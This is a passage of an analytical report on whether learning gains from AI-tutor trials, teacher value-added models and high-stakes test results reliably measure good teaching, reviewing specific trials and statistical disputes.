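Experiments with real students can test some of each side's assumptions, but the existing averages of these experiments' results aren't trustworthy. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) on AI in education. All 39 reported positive findings for AI, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

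Many of the pooled experiments are also small. Chung and colleagues examined a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT and found that a typical group had about 36 students. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study with groups of 36 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, a study of that size will reach statistical significance in AI's favour only when chance has inflated its result to more than four times the true effect. The main trials are mostly much larger and are better considered individually.

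### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions over a semester with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had guidance from teachers and instructions to withhold the answer. The rest had only their textbook and notes. At the end of each session, everyone took an exam on the same material without AI.

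| Practised with | Practice score, relative to the textbook group | Exam score, relative to the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students scored far higher in practice with either chatbot than with a textbook. On the exam at the end of the same session, however, students who had used GPT Base did worse than those who had used the textbook, presumably because many of them had taken its answers and skipped the thinking. GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but its very large lead from practice was gone. The exam was an easy standard to meet, since it came within minutes and covered what students had just practised. Even so, practice scores had ranked GPT Base and the textbook in the wrong order.

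Walker, Fesler and colleagues' November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub describes a semester-long trial at an American university that had a similar result. In the trial, 155 students in a discrete mathematics course got either AI feedback on their proofs and a chatbot, or neither. Early access to the AI raised homework scores but had no significant effect on scores in exams taken without it.

In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026) with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on the post-test than those who first got encouragement and hints, though the students with hints felt more encouraged and more independent. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the hints may explain the conflict with the Turkish result, because teachers supplied the guidance in GPT Tutor while a language model generated the hints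 in this experiment. It may also matter that these students saw the answer only after attempting the task. Developers can't tell from this result whether a blanket ban on giving answers would rule out a method that raises learning gains, or whether relying on the post-test would lead them to choose a method whose benefit is gone in a month.

### One lesson at Harvard

The largest effects come from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 students about surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Half the students learned the first topic at home from an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. Students took a test before each lesson and another straight after it, without AI. They gained about twice as much from the AI tutor as from the class, an effect of 0.73 to 1.3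 standard deviations. They typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

The comparison was demanding because the class used active methods, which had outperformed a good lecture in the earlier physics experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. The result is therefore decent evidence that an AI tutor can teach a well-defined topic better than a good class. But each comparison covers a single lesson, and nobody tested the students again later. KQED points out that the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so it is unclear whether even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin also told KQED that the tutor seemed to help with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones.

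### Optimizing an estimate of mastery in Taipei

The Taipei trial bears most directly on optimization, because its two groups differed only in whether an algorithm chose their problems. The algorithm tried to maximize its own estimate of each student's mastery, not the exam score. It could not have used the exam score as a reward, because students took the exam only once, at the end of five months, after the algorithm had made its last choice. The trial therefore shows how maximizing an algorithm's own estimate of learning affects scores on a separate exam.

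In the trial by Chung and colleagues, the adaptive sequence raised exam scores by 0.15 SD. Students took the exam without AI, and external graders marked it. The trial enrolled 1,047 students, but the analysis covered only 770 because it excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some who weren't comparable with the rest. Losing a quarter of the sample is a worry, though the losses did not differ significantly between the groups. The estimate is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with effects from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Nearly all the benefit seems to have gone to beginners, who gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.01 SD.

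Chung and colleagues describe 0.15 SD as equivalent to as much as six to nine months of schooling. They base this on an estimate that students in high-performing countries gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, which makes 0.15 SD equal to between half and three quarters of a year. The source of that estimate also gives 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year for a broader set of countries, which would make the effect equal to up to a full year. A more basic problem is that the exam tested Python, and nine more months of ordinary school would have taught these students very little of it, so it is hard to say what the conversion means. Chung told The Hechinger Report that it was "not a perfect estimate". It seems best to use the 0.15 SD figure without converting it to months.

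Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report the adaptive group spent about three minutes longer on each. Its students spent roughly an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, a difference of about five hours over ten modules. In a statistical analysis, this extra time and effort accounted for essentially all of the algorithm's effect. Chung and colleagues caution that the analysis can't prove causation, because they did not randomly assign students to spend more time.

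If the explanation is right, the algorithm worked mainly by getting students to keep at each problem longer, as a good teacher does. Someone who shares Holmstrom and Milgrom's worry about unmeasured tasks would still ask what the students would otherwise have done with the five hours. These students may also have been more patient than most, because they had volunteered for a course whose certificate could help them get into university.

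### Tutors that students barely use

The longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools tested Khanmigo. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, through the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. Students who were behind in the other grades continued with the usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

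The outcome measure was the MAP, a standardized test that the district gives every student three times a year. The test is independent, but it closely matched what students practised, because Khan Academy used each student's MAP results to choose practice in the same areas of mathematics. Effects were close to zero in the first year (0.02 SD) and reached 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. Averaged over both years, the gain was about 0.06 SD per school year.

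The trial also produced a larger estimate of about 0.14 SD for a student who attended all year. By the second year, many students in the chosen grades had caught up and left the remedial sessions, and only about 61% of the group was still attending. The estimate is the second-year effect divided by that share. This calculation assumes that the students who left gained nothing from the sessions they had already attended, so it probably overstates the effect. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose 0.14 as the number to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a legitimate estimate, but 0.06 or 0.08 is a better guide to what a district can expect from buying the program for all its remedial students.

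The chatbot probably contributed little to the Tennessee gains. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in classrooms that used their practice time well, so the Tennessee gains are about what the exercises alone would be expected to produce.

The records of what students typed are consistent with this. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, and some requests for jokes. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically,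 but students wrote no more than before.

Low use was a worse problem in a trial of an AI reading tutor for young children in two high-poverty school districts. The children used the tutor so little that the trial could not show whether it works. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

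AI tutors have done better where teachers built them into lessons. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 worked in pairs with Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while their teachers set the objectives and led class discussions. This raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD compared with standard teaching, and students who were already stronger gained more. In eleven schools in Ghana, two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 SD. Both trials compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, so the figures combine the chatbot's effect with the effect of anything the teachers did differently.

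### The Maryland trial and its critic

The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland, where the provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 instructors with 2,379 students for the autumn term of 2025, as they report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant, a chatbot that draws on the instructor's course materials.

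When Liu and colleagues compared only sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower. That result had a P value below 0.10 but did not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD within the same course and by a similar amount across all courses. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

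Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the assistant probably didn't cause this fall in grades. Only about 15% of the students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If it harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 SD (0.29/0.15) to lower the average for everyone with access by 0.29 SD. A fall that large would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single conversation.

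The assistant could still have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors ran their courses differently because they had it. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders or a few courses with unusually many online quizzes could produce a large difference by chance. Final grades also reflect each instructor's standards and, in many courses, include credit for participation, so they don't measure learning gains. Bartanen calls several of the main claims unsupported or wrong, and he seems to be right about the claimed effect of using the tutor.

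The trial also has little bearing on tutors that hold back answers. Instructors could switch the assistant into a mode that guides students towards a solution, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. In about 74% of requests, students asked for information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1% they asked for feedback on their own work. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that a similar assistant in an introductory marketing course made no significant difference to students' performance, interest or confidence.

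### Tests without AI, and tests months later

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a March review for Stanford's AI Hub, found that AI tools reliably improved students' work while students had access to them, but that results were mixed once students worked alone. The review covered 14 studies of tools for students, none from an American school. Much of the evidence was short-term, in one case from a single 20-minute session.

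By November there were 42 such studies, five of them from American schools. Walker and colleagues describe each in a few lines. In at least nine, students took a test or did a task without AI, and the true number is probably a good deal higher because many of the descriptions leave this out. Delayed tests are clearly rare. Seven of the descriptions mention one, and only four give the length of the delay, which was about a week or less in three and 45 days in the fourth.

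Trials that tested students again after about a week had mixed results. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic, and those who used AI knew more both immediately and a week later. In another, novice programmers did better while they had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later, they did no better than students who had worked with a human partner. Oreopoulos and Low mention a further experiment in the Tennessee district, in which AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, which a company optimizing its tutor on that measure would have counted as a clear success, but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later.

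In the 45-day study by Barcaui (2025), 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation about AI using either ChatGPT or traditional sources. Those who used ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But they had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the others, which might explain the whole difference in scores. They also used ordinary ChatGPT without guidance, so the result is weak evidence about programs designed to teach.

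No published trial of an AI tutor appears to show whether the gains last for several months. The Khanmigo trial comes closest. *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), the trial's public registration, includes a plan to measure effects a year after the program ended. In the autumn after the first year, students who had been in the Khanmigo grades were 0.005 SD ahead, effectively nothing. But they had initially gained only about 0.02 SD, and the trial was too small to tell whether a gain of that size had lasted. Students also moved up a grade between the two years, so some went from a Khanmigo grade into a comparison grade, and about a quarter of the second-year comparison group had already used the program.

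### What each side can take from the trials

People who want to optimize tutors on learning gains can cite the trial in Turkey, where GPT Base would have looked like a success without the exam. They can also cite several other studies in which students enjoyed learning with AI more but didn't learn more. In the Taipei trial, an algorithm that optimized an imperfect estimate of mastery raised scores on a separate exam, which also supports their case. However, the algorithm could choose only among four levels of difficulty, and every student had to solve a minimum number of harder problems in each module, so it had few ways to raise the estimate without improving learning. The trial supports mild optimization on a sensible proxy, which many critics would already accept.

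Critics can point out that the effects are smallest under the conditions closest to what schools want. The gain was about 1 SD on a test right after one lesson at Harvard, 0.15 SD on an exam after five months in Taipei, and less than 0.1 SD on a standardized test after a year in Tennessee. The students, tutors and comparisons differ too much to attribute this pattern to the tests alone, but a developer who picked the tutor with the largest published gain would mostly be picking the shortest study. The choice of test can matter even within one study. In 13 American schools, sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, scored 10.5 points higher than a comparison group on their state's reading test, but no better on the MAP. That study did not assign students at random, so the difference may have other causes.

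The Tennessee trial shows a problem with contracts that pay by results. If the district had paid for the gains, it would have paid largely for practice time that its own schools had scheduled, regardless of who built the chatbot. That may still be good value at about $15 per student per year, but it is a poor way to find out which tutor teaches best.

None of these trials tests the critics' main prediction, that measured gains stop reflecting learning when a tutor is heavily optimized for them, because none trained a chatbot's replies on real students' test scores. A trial that did so would need to give the students a different test some months later. The Tennessee figures suggest it would also need about 2,450 students in each group to reliably detect a lasting difference of 0.08 SD between two tutors, even if every student took the later test.

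## Do score gains identify good teaching?

Researchers have studied whether score gains identify good teachers for much longer than they have studied AI tutors, and with data on millions of children. Their findings bear on the first condition for optimizing tutors on gains, that a larger gain reflects better teaching rather than luck or students who are easier to teach. Researchers examined the question closely because teachers' jobs depended on it. By the time *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016) appeared, 44 American states had at least begun to use score gains to evaluate teachers.

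### How a value-added estimate works

A teacher's value-added is an estimate of her effect on test scores, after allowing for her students' earlier scores and background. It usually comes from a regression, an equation that a computer fits to the scores of many students at once. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015) give a standard version in *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the research. Slightly simplified, it is

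$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \mu_j + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Yᵢₜ is student i's score at the end of year t, and Yᵢₜ₋₁ is her score a year earlier. X covers facts about the student, such as whether her family is poor, and S covers facts about her class and school, such as her classmates' average earlier score. μ is what teacher j adds, and ε is everything the equation leaves out, including luck on the day of the test. The βs are a constant and three weights, set to make the equation fit the scores as closely as possible.

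The weight on the earlier score, β₁, is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. A child who starts the year 1 SD above average should therefore finish it about 0.7 SD above average with an ordinary teacher. Anyone who judged that teacher by subtracting the first score from the second would wrongly blame them for a loss of about 0.3 SD. Raw learning gains have the same problem when one AI tutor's students start well ahead of another's.

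To estimate μ, one can predict each student's score from everything except the teacher, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and average the differences over the class. If a class of 25 finishes 0.20 SD above its prediction, the teacher's raw estimate is 0.20. But that is probably too high, because teachers with very good results have usually had some luck as well. Statisticians therefore shrink the estimate toward the average (zero) by multiplying it by its reliability, the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between teachers:

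$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_\mu}{\sigma^2_\mu + (\sigma^2_\theta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon / n)/T}$$

The numerator is the variance of teachers' true effects. The denominator adds two kinds of noise. One kind, such as a dog barking outside during the test, affects a whole class and has variance σ²_θ. The other affects students individually and has variance σ²_ε. Having more students per class (n) reduces only the second kind, while having more classes (T) reduces both.

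Nobody can observe a teacher's true effect, so researchers estimate reliability from how well her results in one year predict her results in another. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) found a reliability of 0.43 for one year of elementary school mathematics results. The teacher whose class finished 0.20 SD above its prediction should therefore expect an effect of about 0.09 SD on her next class. Three years of results would raise the reliability to about 0.69 if teachers' effects stayed constant, but they change over time. Results from seven years earlier had a reliability of only 0.25.

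### The dispute over sorting

Schools don't assign students to teachers at random. Some parents push for a particular teacher, and principals may give difficult children to whoever handles them best. The regression adjusts for this sorting only if earlier scores and the other recorded facts capture the differences between students that affect their scores.

In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein used three common value-added models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' effects on their students' gains in fourth grade. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what her students learned the year before, yet he found large "effects" in data from North Carolina. Schools must have sorted students into fifth-grade classes in ways related to their earlier gains.

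The fifth-grade estimates could still be right. Suppose a school puts the children with the highest fourth-grade scores into one class. Their fifth-grade teacher will appear to have raised their fourth-grade gains, but a model of her fifth-grade results adjusts for fourth-grade scores, so this kind of sorting may not bias her estimate. Koedel and colleagues cite later work showing that a model can fail Rothstein's check even when its estimates are unbiased, and report that Rothstein has acknowledged that failing the check does not prove bias.

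Chetty and colleagues looked for bias more directly, with records of about 2.5 million students in New York City. They first used tax data to check whether facts that schools don't have, such as family income and home ownership, would change the predictions. The predictions changed by 0.3% at most.

Their main test used teachers who changed schools or grades. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade teachers, and an average teacher replaces one with a value-added of 0.20 SD. The grade's average value-added falls by 0.05 SD, so if the estimates are right, the next year's fourth-graders should score about 0.05 SD lower than their predecessors. If half of the departing teacher's apparent effect came from the students she usually got, scores should fall by only half as much. Chetty and colleagues call the missing fraction *forecast bias*. They estimated it at 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%.

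Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and at first got almost the same result. Scores changed by 1.03 points for every point value-added predicted. But students' scores from the year before they had these teachers also changed, by 0.14 points for every predicted point, so grades whose teaching staff improved also tended to receive stronger students. After adjusting for this, he estimated forecast bias at around 15%.

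Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied to Rothstein that students' earlier scores are not an independent check on value-added, because researchers use earlier scores to calculate it. If a teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade in the same school, and her fourth-grade class happened to score well by chance, those scores raise both her value-added and the earlier scores of the fifth-graders she now teaches. When they left out teachers who had taught the same students the year before, the relationship between value-added and earlier scores in New York fell from 0.17 to a statistically insignificant 0.05, and the main result did not change significantly. Rothstein's best counterargument is that he found a similar pattern using only student characteristics such as poverty and ethnicity, which aren't calculated from test scores. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern in New York.

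### Right on average, wrong about individuals

The disagreement hardly matters for some purposes, such as estimating how much a school system's scores would rise if it hired more teachers with high value-added. Chetty and colleagues point out that even with Rothstein's adjustments, at least 86% of the differences in value-added reflect teachers' real effects on scores.

A teacher whose job depends on her score may not be able to, because forecasts can be accurate on average and still wrong about her. Let b be the amount by which a teacher's estimate would still be off after unlimited years of data. The slope λ, which is the real change in scores for each point of predicted change, is then

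$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu) + \mathrm{cov}(\mu, b)}{V(\mu) + V(b) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(\mu, b)}$$

where V is a variance and cov a covariance. Set the variance of true effects to 1. If teachers' individual biases have nothing to do with how good they are, a slope of 0.85 implies that the variance of the biases is about 0.18. If better teachers tend to get harder students, with a correlation of −0.3, the same slope implies about 0.32.

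Rothstein concludes from calculations of this kind that the biases are probably 10% to 35% as large as teachers' true effects in variance terms, or between a third and three fifths as large in standard deviations. He estimates that such bias would cause around 25% of teachers to be misclassified even in a best case. Chetty and colleagues don't accept the assumptions behind his conversion, but they concede that their method cannot measure individual teachers' bias and that this bias could be even larger than he suggests.

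Random assignment avoids much of this argument. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reports results for more than a thousand teachers in six districts, from the Gates Foundation-funded Measures of Effective Teaching project. The researchers predicted teachers' effects from one year's value-added, classroom observations and student surveys. The next year they randomly assigned class lists among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school. For every point of predicted difference between teachers, students' scores differed by 0.96 points overall, 1.04 in mathematics and 0.70 in English.

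Many students didn't stay with the teacher they were randomly assigned, so only about 30% of the difference in quality between assigned teachers reached the students. The researchers had to correct for this. If the assigned teachers differed by 0.10 SD, for example, the students' actual teachers differed by only about 0.03 SD, so a 0.03 SD difference in scores counted as a perfect prediction. The correction is standard but makes the results imprecise. The overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.20, and the English figure from 0.28 to 1.11.

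Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, add that the experiment mostly left out the teachers whose estimates are most likely to be biased. A school could take part only if its principal thought each teacher suitable for the others' students, which tends to exclude, for example, a Spanish-speaking teacher who gets all the students still learning English. The experiment also couldn't compare teachers in different schools. These are serious limits, especially for gains in English. But if gains in mathematics mostly reflected which students a teacher got, the predictions should have failed under random assignment, and they didn't.

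### Unstable rankings and the Houston case

Even an unbiased estimate is of limited use if it changes a lot from year to year. Koedel and colleagues report that a teacher's estimates in adjacent years correlate at 0.18 to 0.64, with the lowest correlations from models that compare teachers only within schools. At a correlation of 0.5, about 44% of teachers in the top fifth one year will stay there the next, compared with 20% if rankings were random. Performance measures for salespeople and baseball players are about as unstable, and one year's estimate predicts a teacher's performance over her whole career better than it predicts her next year. A school can reasonably use an estimate this noisy as one piece of information among several, but it is a poor basis for dismissing someone after one bad year.

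The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) similarly warned that rankings are unstable even under the best conditions, and that more years of data don't help if a model consistently undervalues teachers of certain students. It neither endorsed nor condemned particular uses of the models, but noted that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in scores to teachers.

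That range does not show that teachers matter little, though people often cite it as if it did. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher 1 SD better than average raises mathematics scores by 0.14 SD a year, which is only about 2% of the variance (0.14 squared) but almost exactly the gain that the adaptive sequence of problems achieved in Taipei. The association also considered value-added better suited to comparing training programmes than individual teachers, because averaging over many teachers removes much of the noise.

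Houston's school district used value-added scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. From 2011 to 2015, it bought the scores from the software company SAS and rated teachers "well below" average if they scored more than two standard errors below it. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of them left.

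SAS kept its method secret, even from the district, which never audited the scores. Rothstein, the teachers' expert witness, could not reproduce them, even with much more access to the computer code than any teacher had. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly. Because each score depended on all the others, it would have had to pay for a new analysis, which could have changed every teacher's result. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this a "house-of-cards fragility" and allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no fair chance to challenge their scores.

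But the court rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Rothstein himself had testified to fairly good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. The case therefore shows little about whether value-added is accurate, but its lesson for tutoring contracts is that schools should be able to check the numbers. A district that pays a vendor for gains the vendor calculates from its own records, by an undisclosed method, is in no better position than Houston was.

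### What carries over to AI tutors

Platforms can test a tutor on far more students than any teacher has. But if a trial assigns whole classes, the formula for reliability still applies, and reliability depends more on the number of classes than on the number of students. This is why the Maryland trial was imprecise despite its size.

Even when a platform randomly assigns individual students to tutors, part of the winning tutor's lead is luck, and the share depends on the size of the test. Suppose a company tests 20 tutors whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, and the error in measuring each is also 0.05 SD. The standard deviation of the measured results is then √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071 SD. The best of 20 results is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the winner appears to lead by 0.13 SD. But the reliability of the results is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.05²),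 or one half, so only about 0.07 SD of the lead is real, and the company could advertise twice the true lead without cheating.

An error of 0.05 is roughly what a test with 400 students per tutor would have, if nobody adjusted for pre-test scores. Smaller tests make the winner look better and actually find worse tutors:

| Students per tutor | Measurement error (SD) | Winner's apparent lead (SD) | Winner's real lead (SD) |
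|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With perfect measurement, the best tutor would lead by 0.09 SD. Choosing by measured gains works fairly well with 400 students per tutor and is close to useless with 25. Shrinkage matters most when tutors are tested on different numbers of students. A tutor that leads by 0.13 SD among 100 students has an expected real lead of 0.03 SD, while one that leads by 0.08 SD among 1,600 students has an expected real lead of 0.06 SD. The company should therefore prefer the second.

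This arithmetic doesn't work if students or schools choose their own tutors, because sorting then biases the results again, and more data won't remove that bias. Suppose the bias is unrelated to the tutors' quality and its variance is 35% of the variance in their true effects (the top of Rothstein's range). Even with unlimited users, the real lead of the tutor with the best result would average 0.080 SD, slightly less than the 0.083 SD from a randomized test with 1,600 students per tutor.

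Adjusting for pre-test scores would remove some of the bias. In New York, value-added models that left out students' earlier scores had a forecast bias of over 40%, while controlling for a student's own earlier scores reduced it to about 5%. The reduction would probably be smaller for AI tutors, because students can choose how often to use them, whereas families have limited influence over which teacher a child gets. A student's pre-test score may not reflect the persistence that makes her open a tutor every evening.

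Sorting can also affect a randomized trial if students leave before the post-test. If all the students who would have scored in the lowest tenth quit because a tutor frustrated them, the average score would rise by about 0.19 SD without anyone having learned more. That increase is larger than the whole effect in Taipei. A fair comparison has to follow up the students who quit, or at least show that the tutors lost similar students.

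An AI tutor's results may also go out of date faster than a teacher's, because teachers change gradually, while a company can replace the language model behind its tutor overnight. A school that buys a tutor because of last autumn's trial may get a different model from the one students used in the trial.

### Which kind of good teaching

So far, "good teaching" has meant teaching that raises scores on the usual tests. The random assignments in the Measures of Effective Teaching project also let us check other outcomes. When a teacher's record predicted a gain of 1 SD on state tests, her students gained about 0.7 SD on tests that required conceptual understanding in mathematics or written answers in reading. This suggests that most of what these teachers added wasn't specific to one test.

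But this result is an average over many teachers, and the link is much weaker for any one of them. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same assignments and found that teachers' value-added on state tests was only weakly related to their effects on complex open-ended tasks and on students' grit and effort in class. Rothstein and Mathis note that no combination of the project's measures had a correlation above about 0.25 with teachers' measured effects on the more demanding tests a year later. Noise in the later measurements explains some of that weakness. Still, a school that wants students who can explain their reasoning can't assume it should hire the teacher with the best state-test results, and the same caution applies to AI tutors.

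This research gives a good deal of support to people who want to optimize tutors on learning gains. Teachers with high measured gains raise scores even when students are assigned to them at random, and the most persistent critic of value-added measures disputes perhaps 15% of the effect. Platforms can also fix the worst problems, small samples and the sorting of students, more easily than schools can. Critics can reply that a tutor chosen this way is good at raising the scores it was chosen on, but only probably good at anything else.

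They can also cite a talk, summarized in the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Value-added measures of teachers*, in which Rothstein said that nearly everything researchers had learned by 2012 about the accuracy of value-added came from places where little depended on the scores. Teachers there had little reason to raise scores by any means other than teaching, so the findings may not hold where scores become the goal, as Campbell warned.

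## Do score gains stay meaningful under pressure?

Campbell's warning can be checked, because American schools have been under pressure to raise test scores since the 1980s. Many of their students also took an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody had much reason to prepare them for. If gains on the pressured test reflect learning, most of those gains should also appear on the audit test. Results obtained without this pressure can't show whether gains stay meaningful under it, as *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook chapter on test-based accountability, also argues.

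### How scores rise faster than knowledge

A mathematics test can't cover everything students were supposed to learn in a year, so it samples part of the material, much as a poll samples voters, and the score is used to estimate how much of the whole they know. Suppose the year's syllabus contains 200 skills and a student has mastered 120 of them, or 60%. On a test that draws its questions at random from the whole syllabus, she'll score about 60%. If her teacher helps her master 20 more skills, she'll know 70% and score about 70%.

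Now suppose the test always draws on the same 80 skills, and the teacher has noticed. The student starts out knowing 48 of them. If all 20 new skills come from those 80, she'll know 68 of them and score 85%, but she'll still know only 70% of the syllabus. Of her 25-point gain, 15 points are score inflation. If the extra practice also causes her to lose 20 untested skills, she'll still score 85% but know no more of the syllabus than before.

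Coaching on question formats works in a similar way. A student who has practised finding areas only from labelled diagrams may not be able to solve the same problem when it is written as a sentence about carpets. Texas made this kind of practice easy in the 1990s by publishing the questions after each year's test and using very similar questions, terminology and graphics the next year (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*). Some schools hired outside contractors to help with the coaching.

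Schools can also concentrate on students just below a pass mark. In a class of 25 with a pass mark of 60, moving three students from 58 to 60 raises the pass rate by 12 percentage points but the class average by only about a quarter of a point. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach found that when Chicago's schools came under this kind of pressure, students in the middle of the range scored higher and the weakest students did not. A tutoring contract that pays for each student who reaches a benchmark creates the same incentive, while one that pays for the average gain does not.

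Keeping weak students away from the test also raises the average, as happens when they quit a trial early. Some teachers cheat, and in Atlanta they did so for ten years before anyone in charge tried to stop it.

An AI tutor trained on post-test gains could produce the first two kinds of score inflation without anyone intending it, but the other three require human involvement.

### One district, two tests

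The classic audit is *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), which studied a large, poor urban district that took part anonymously. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar one. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and recovered within four years.

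In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. In mathematics, the median school scored about four months of schooling lower than it had on the same test in 1986. It also scored about six months lower than on the district's own Test B that spring, after an adjustment for the different ages of the two tests' national norms. Roughly 750 students had taken both tests, and their median national percentile ranks show the gap directly:

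| Subject | Test B (the district's own) | Test C (the audit) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

The reading result is an exception, perhaps because reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

To check whether Test C simply covered different mathematics, the researchers wrote another test that matched Test B's content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. They allowed for its greater difficulty by trying it out in two other districts. Students in the anonymous district still scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

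Teachers had been preparing students for Test C in 1986, so that year's scores were probably inflated too. The fall on Test C since then therefore doesn't show that children were learning less.

### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies used a better-known audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that outsiders give to a sample of students in each state. The results have no consequences for the students or their schools.

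Kentucky began paying and penalizing schools according to their test results in the 1990s, and scores rose sharply. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron) investigated whether the gains were real and found that mathematics scores had risen roughly four times as much on the state's test as on NAEP. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit than improved knowledge for their schools' first gains.

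In Texas, scores on the state test helped determine who graduated and how the state judged teachers and principals. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, and the rest of the country improved by a similar amount. Texas's NAEP gains clearly exceeded the nation's in only one of three comparisons, fourth-grade mathematics. Scores there rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD over four years, but gains on the state test were even larger.

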